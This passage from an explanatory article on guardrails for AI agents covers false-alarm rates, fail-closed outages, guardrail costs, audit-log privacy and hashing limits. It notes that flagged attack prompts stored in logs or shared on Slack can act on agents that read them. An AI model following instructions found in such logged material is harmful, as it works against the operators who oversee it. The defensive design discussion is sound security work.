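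At Aegis's false-alarm rate of 1.2% per call, a job with 20 calls would have about a 21% chance of at least one wrongful stop if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since all six false alarms in the test came from the same kind of database query. Aegis would therefore wrongly stop agents that write such queries much more often than average, and might never wrongly stop other agents. The operator can adjust the rule for that one tool and leave it in force elsewhere.

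Failing closed causes outages when a protection breaks. Anthropic originally ran Cowork's whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure during start-up made the product unusable. It then moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside, so that the agent could still help the user if the virtual machine failed. The same approach would suit many gateways. When the guardrail service is down, the operator could keep lookups running and stop only emails and payments.

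Mandatory guardrails also cost money and use up capacity. AWS charges separately for each guardrail enforced on a request, and the usage counts towards the limits of the account that made the call. A security team could therefore push an application over its limit by adding a guardrail, without changing the application itself.

### A store of everyone's messages

A gateway that keeps full messages gathers contracts, bank details and passwords from every department in one place. Aegis, for instance, keeps the arguments of blocked calls in its audit trail. Zhu and Wang argue that a complete transcript is neither necessary nor always safe, and record only categories, reason codes, limited identifiers and hashes. An operator who keeps only the hash of a message can still show that a guardrail checked it. But hashes protect short values less well than long documents, because someone who obtains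 the log could hash every possible account number and look for a match.

Minimal records make investigation harder, because a reviewer can't tell from a reason code whether a blocked email was dangerous or just oddly worded. A sensible compromise is to keep minimal records for all traffic and full content only for flagged messages, for a short time and with separate access rights.

Flagged messages are themselves a risk, because they may contain instructions that work on an agent. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the successful prompt in an internal Slack discussion before someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent read it. A company that lets an agent summarise its security log faces the same risk.

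Employees also type things into an agent that their employer has no need to read, such as a request for help with a letter about an illness. A content guardrail must process this text, and a full log keeps it for anyone with access. Blocking connections and keeping credentials in a gateway protect the company without inspecting what employees write, which is another reason to use these measures first. If the company does inspect content, it can reduce the intrusion by telling staff what it records, masking personal details before storage, and requiring a stated reason before anyone searches the log by name.
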